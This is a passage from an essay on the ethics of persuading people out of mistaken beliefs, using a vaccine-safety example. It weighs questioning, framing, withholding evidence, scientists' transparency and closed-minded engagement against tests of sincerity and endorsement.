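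Failed predictions can still trouble people in such communities. McCormick (2023), in *Engaging with “Fringe” Beliefs*, cites Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse on QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret group of Satan-worshipping paedophiles. When QAnon's predictions failed, believers needed explanations, and some lost confidence in the theory or gave it up.

### Asking questions instead of arguing

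In *An Alternative to Argumentation*, on the Blog of the APA, Isaac Wiegman argues that a person making a direct argument does the listener's reasoning for them, by deciding which reasons come up and where they lead. A direct argument also sets up a contest, because the listener can accept it only by admitting they were wrong. Wiegman recommends asking questions until you understand how the other person sees the matter, and only then pointing to evidence they may have missed.

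Even so, a direct argument isn't always an imposition. Wiegman compares changing someone's beliefs to surgery. Patients can't take out their own appendix, but nobody thinks of the surgeon who does it as an opponent. Similarly, someone who is uneasy about one of their beliefs might ask a friend to argue them out of it.

Questions can also show people how little they know. In an experiment Wiegman describes, people who had to explain how a social policy works became less extreme in their political opinions, while people who only had to give reasons for the policy did not. Someone who thinks voter fraud is common might become less sure if a relative asks how a person would commit it without getting caught. Mara could ask Theo how an agency would hide a dangerous side effect from the doctors who treat it.

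Suitable Reasons barely applies to questions, because a question offers no reason. Testimonial Honesty does apply, because a persuader can use a question to hide an intention. Mara asks about doctors in order to argue that secrecy is implausible. If she pretends to be curious, she hides this from Theo and lets him think he came up with the point himself. He would have less to object to if she said, "I doubt they could hide it, but tell me how you think they would."

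Asking for explanations can weaken true beliefs as well as false ones. Few people could explain how regulators detect rare harms, and Mara may not be able to either. Still, it is reasonable to become less confident when you find you can't explain something you thought you understood. Theo would probably endorse this questioning if his sister answered the same questions, but not if she questioned only his side. The method takes time. It may also change her mind, which Wiegman sees as one of its attractions.

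### Fitting the message to the target's values

Framing can involve presenting climate change to conservatives as a business opportunity, as Kahan proposes, or choosing a spokesperson whose values the audience shares, such as a religious leader. Kahan says that science needs "better marketing". He says the goal is to let people consider the best available scientific information with an open mind, not to make them accept any particular conclusion. McKenna's defence of framing as a way to remove a block succeeds only if framing does help people consider the information openly.

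But a frame might win people over only because it suits their politics. The elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, suggests a test for this. According to the model, people who are motivated and likely to think hard about an issue assess a message on its merits, while others rely on quick rules, such as supporting whatever their party supports. Suppose communicators present climate change as a business opportunity and vary the quality of the evidence they give. Strong evidence should persuade people much more than weak evidence if the frame has made them more open to evidence, but the quality should make little difference if the frame has only triggered a party rule.

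Theo cares about his neighbours, so Mara might present vaccination as a way to protect the older people on his street, and she can do so sincerely if she believes it does. Their protection gives him a reason to want a safe vaccine, but it isn't evidence that this one is safe. If her appeal prompts him to look at evidence he had been ignoring, he would probably be glad she made it. If it made him feel selfish for asking about side effects, he would have good reason to object, because she would have discouraged him from inquiring.

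Framing can fail the sincerity test and still pass the endorsement test. For example, a communicator who does not value enterprise could tell conservatives that she is speaking to their values and not her own, as in reasoning from conjecture. But they may understand the issue less well. McKenna grants that people who consciously work through a wide range of reasons are more likely to understand an issue than people who respond to a frame.

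### Withholding evidence for the target's benefit

Mara might want to avoid mentioning that the agency once approved a dangerous drug, because she expects Theo to make too much of it. This would be epistemic paternalism. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, defines it as:

1. interfering with a person's inquiry;
2. without consulting that person;
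3. in order to benefit them epistemically, for instance by helping them reach true beliefs.

In 1991 Alvin Goldman defended some interference of this kind, using the rules that keep certain evidence from jurors as a leading example. Simpson also accepts it in a few everyday cases. A lecturer who suspects that a student paid someone to write an essay might leave out the student's defensive reaction when asking a colleague to assess the evidence, because the colleague could easily misinterpret the reaction.

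Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij both treat education as a precedent. Goldman notes that health classes don't give drug dealers equal time to defend the safety of drugs. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests that if an accurate account of the risks would confuse students, teachers might even withhold it and tell them that all drugs are bad. Simpson thinks drug education does little to recommend this approach, since oversimplified lessons may have left many people with false beliefs about marijuana, alcohol and prescription painkillers. Good teachers also consult their students, in that they adapt lessons to what interests them and what they are ready to learn.

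Simpson's main objection is that it is hard to benefit people epistemically without consulting them. If you hide an unreliable book about the Vietnam War from a library reader, you may help her, but her interests could shift as she reads, and the book might be a good introduction to whatever she wants to know next. You would probably do better to ask her what she is looking for, but then you would no longer be acting paternalistically.

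Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, adds that withholding evidence about one question can distort people's reasoning about others. If Theo never hears about the dangerous drug, he may judge the vaccine more accurately but trust the agency too much about his next prescription. Joshi concludes that a paternalist would need to know far more than people usually do. Even Ahlstrom-Vij requires the paternalist to think it likely that everyone affected will benefit.

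Mara's silence about the drug fails the endorsement test, because Theo would consider the drug highly relevant. Whether it passes the sincerity test depends, as in Anna's case, on whose view of relevance counts. Simplifying is easier to defend. Mara can say that a safe vaccine seriously harms about 1 person in 100,000 without explaining how statisticians estimate this. If the estimate is rough enough to affect how much Theo would rely on it, she only needs to add that it is rough.

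### Whether scientists must be open

Stephen John defends a broader exception for experts. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He holds that experts' duties to non-experts ultimately depend on what furthers the non-experts' epistemic interests.

According to Breakey's summary, John thinks that the public has a false "folk philosophy of science", on which scientists never hold on to a theory dogmatically or leave out data. John regards both as proper parts of scientific practice. When the "climategate" controversy showed people how climate research normally works, many mistook normal conduct for misconduct and came to doubt well-established claims. John concludes that openness can leave people with worse beliefs.

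McKenna points out that most scientific questions have lower stakes than climate change. McKenna also uses John's own explanation of why people reject science, which is that they suspect scientists of making claims to serve their own interests. If scientists hide the compromises in their work, they give people a reason for this suspicion. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people cited an apparent lack of transparency as evidence that politics was driving public health advice. McKenna doubts that careless communication is the main cause of distrust but thinks it contributes.

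*Lying increases trust in science* complicates the reply about trust, because it finds that openness about good news increases trust but openness about bad news reduces it. An institution that wanted only to be trusted would therefore have a motive to lie. The paper's preferred solution is to teach people not to expect science to be perfect, which would correct the mistaken picture that worries John instead of working around it. John could answer that such teaching is slow and some decisions are urgent. This is a fair point about emergencies, but it only weakly supports a general policy.

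Moore (2018) replies to John with a survey published in 1961, in which 90 percent of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, though they had no good evidence for this. Moore argues that experts often distrust lay people, and that this matters at least as much as lay people's distrust of experts. Kelsall also rejects John's position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*. Figdor (2023) argues in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* that science journalism exposes the weaknesses of that position.

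An expert who follows John's advice can fail both tests. She may assert well-established claims she doesn't accept, and she may hide things because her listeners would take them into account. Theo could happily let a scientist skip the technical details of a trial, but he would not endorse her leaving out a problem to keep him from doubting the result.

### People known to reason badly

Anna only suspected that Bob would reason badly, whereas Mara has evidence that Theo does. Theo treats eleven stories as strong evidence against a harm, even though the stories could hardly reveal it. Breakey considers whether a persuader has more freedom when there is evidence that the other person reasons badly.

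Breakey thinks it is often acceptable to withhold true but misleading evidence from children. Teachers do this partly because young pupils could draw the wrong conclusion from it. This isn't wrong, because the duty to respect autonomy is much weaker towards children, and because education should gradually make them able to judge such decisions for themselves. Breakey borrows a condition from David Godden, who suggests that epistemic paternalism is justified only if it empowers people enough to understand and endorse the interference. A single omission probably won't meet this condition, but a long education might.

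Breakey doesn't allow the same freedom with adults. Everyone is partly rational and partly irrational, so a persuader can choose to work with a person's sound reasoning instead of treating the flaws as decisive. Theo reasoned correctly from his assumptions about the agency, and he may be able to follow the arithmetic about rare harms. His mistake gives Mara a reason to show him that arithmetic, but it doesn't entitle her to control what he knows.

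Breakey also denies that good epistemic aims make deception more acceptable. Lawyers withhold information under publicly known rules, but John's scientists would do so secretly. Interfering with people's ability to think is, if anything, an extra cause for concern.

### Giving up on persuasion by reasons

Mara might eventually decide that no argument will convince Theo. Fritz calls a person epistemically hopeless about a true claim *p*, relative to a body of information *i* and a degree of rationality *r*, if and only if:

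1. even if the person had *i* and reasoned as well as *r* requires, this would not bring them to believe *p*;
2. for some significant period, their information will not be better than *i* and their reasoning will not be better than *r*.

Rationality here means following good rules for forming and revising beliefs, whatever the beliefs are about. So a hopeless person need not be stupid.

The second condition matters to Mara. The agency's announcement would not convince Theo, however carefully he thought about it. But if she could show him the agency's record this afternoon, his information would soon improve, so it would be too early to call him hopeless.

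Fritz denies that regarding someone this way is always disrespectful. Suppose your friend Wes thinks all taxation is wrong. After many long conversations, you both agree to drop the subject, and you conclude that further discussion would not change his mind. You can still make plans together, keep your promises to each other, and think highly of his intelligence.

In Fritz's Cousin Gary case, by contrast, Gary has wronged your uncle but doesn't believe it, and he won't apologise unless someone convinces him. Your persuasive aunt has just tried and failed. You will probably fail too, but Gary is willing to talk, and an apology would be worth the effort. Fritz thinks you have a moral reason not to treat it as settled that Gary can't be persuaded, because even a small chance of success makes trying the better choice. You can still be very confident that he won't change his mind, just as someone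 can buy a lottery ticket while expecting to lose. Mara is in much the same position if Theo's health is at stake and he is willing to listen.

If a persuader gives up on convincing someone through reasons that a vaccine is safe, she can no longer sincerely argue with him about it. She can respectfully stop trying to persuade him. But if she keeps trying to make him believe it by other means, she will be managing him, which he is unlikely to endorse. Stopping could also be a mistake, since she may have misjudged whether he would respond to reasons.

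### Engaging with a mind already made up

McCormick recommends using what the philosopher Jeremy Fantl calls closed-minded engagement to keep talking to people with "fringe" beliefs. These are false beliefs that plenty of accessible evidence counts against, such as that the Earth is flat. In closed-minded engagement, you listen with real interest and try to understand how the person came to hold the belief, but you are not open to adopting it yourself.

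In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Fantl argues that it is hard to engage honestly with arguments against what you know. If you know something, you may know that an argument against it is misleading even before you can find the flaw. You should not then engage with the argument open-mindedly, because that would mean being willing to lose confidence if you couldn't find the flaw. But if you engage with a closed mind, you can easily mislead people by seeming open. Fantl's example is the Listening Project, which tries to resolve community disputes. One of its members, Walters, asks a man with racist beliefs gentle, accepting questions. Fantl objects that Walters can't reveal his disagreement and doesn't fully explain why he is asking. Admitting that his mind was closed would be honest, but it would probably put the man on the defensive.

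McCormick argues that people can withhold something without deceiving anyone. If a friend is unreasonably angry, saying so at once often doesn't help. Listening first can make people feel secure enough to consider new information later. McCormick also thinks that Strawson's objective stance can sometimes be part of respecting someone. Mark Schroeder says that when his wife complains that the jasmine is growing slowly, he might wonder whether she has had a bad afternoon. McCormick goes further and argues that insisting on reasons from her at that moment would fail to respect her.

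The comparison with anger is only partly helpful. A tired person can usually see afterwards why you didn't argue with them. But the man talking to Walters may think he and Walters are trying to find something out together, and he may speak more freely because he thinks Walters could change his mind. If so, he has reason to feel misled. Walters could tell him at the start, "I disagree with you and I hope you'll change your mind, but I'd like to understand how you came to think this." That would meet the endorsement condition, even if it persuaded fewer people.

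McCormick wants people to notice what sustains their beliefs. Someone might believe in the goodness of humanity partly because it makes her cheerful, and keep the belief after admitting this. But someone who believes in a Satanic conspiracy because it gives her a community can't endorse that as her reason and go on believing as before. A persuader who helps her see this relies on a standard she already has.

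Theo is a poor candidate for this treatment. Health agencies have made serious mistakes, so Mara should be open to learning that this one is less reliable than she thinks, though she can be closed-minded about the arithmetic.

### Present standards and the capacity to improve them

These responses raise the question of what Mara has to respect. It might be the standards Theo has now, because he uses them to govern his own thinking, or it might be mainly his capacity to reason, which includes his capacity to improve those standards.

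Any persuader can claim to be improving someone, which is one reason to respect Theo's present standards. Simpson uses Michael Garnett's notion of a "foreign will" to explain part of what epistemic autonomy protects. Another person's will is not foreign to you if you would endorse it, or at least not reject it. If Mara directs Theo's inquiry in ways he would reject, she subjects him to a foreign will, even if he ends up reasoning better.

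Prudence's case supports the opposite conclusion. The cult gave her the standards by which she dismisses astronomy, and it is strange to think that respecting her means protecting what the cult did to her. Breakey also notes that respect for epistemic autonomy involves a real standard of good reasoning, including logic and resistance to bias. On this view, if Mara doesn't point out a mistake that Theo could easily correct, she underestimates him.

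Godden's condition is one way to respect someone's capacity without letting persuaders do as they like. It is stricter than asking whether people are grateful afterwards, because they must understand what the persuader did to them and be better able to think. The retreat that wore Theo down would not meet it. But applying the condition still requires predicting whether people will later approve. Ahlstrom-Vij says many adults come to appreciate lessons that once seemed pointless. Simpson asks how many others still think the lessons were pointless, and whether people are more grateful for teaching that took account of their interests.

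The table shows which responses are acceptable on each answer.

| Mara's response | If she must respect Theo's present standards | If she must respect his capacity to improve them |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the difference openly | Acceptable | Acceptable, though she may need to explain his mistake as well |
| Using a shared standard | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Asking questions | Acceptable if she is open about her purpose | Acceptable on the same condition, and often the best choice |
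| Fitting the message to his values | Acceptable if it leads him to evidence that he counts | Acceptable if it also leaves him better able to assess evidence |
| Withholding evidence | Unacceptable unless he has agreed to it | Unacceptable as a single act, but perhaps acceptable in a long education |
| Giving up on reasons | Acceptable if she stops trying to change his mind | Acceptable only if she has little chance of helping him |

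The two answers differ most over the neighbours' stories. If Mara has to respect only the standards Theo has now, she may tell him all eleven stories, say that they don't impress her, and let him draw his own conclusion. If she has to respect his capacity to improve, this isn't enough, because she would still be encouraging a bad habit.

The endorsement condition falls between these answers, since it counts only standards that the person would keep after a challenge. Mara therefore has a reason to challenge Theo's standards instead of guessing whether he would keep them. She can tell him the stories and then show him the arithmetic about rare harms. He may decide that he needs a better method or find a fault in her figures. Either way, he will have used his current standards to decide whether to keep them.

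Prudence may have no standard that such a challenge could start from. A persuader who respects only her present standards could then do little more than say openly what he believes and wait. One who respects her capacity could also invite her to spend time among people who think differently, as long as he told her why and she was free to refuse.
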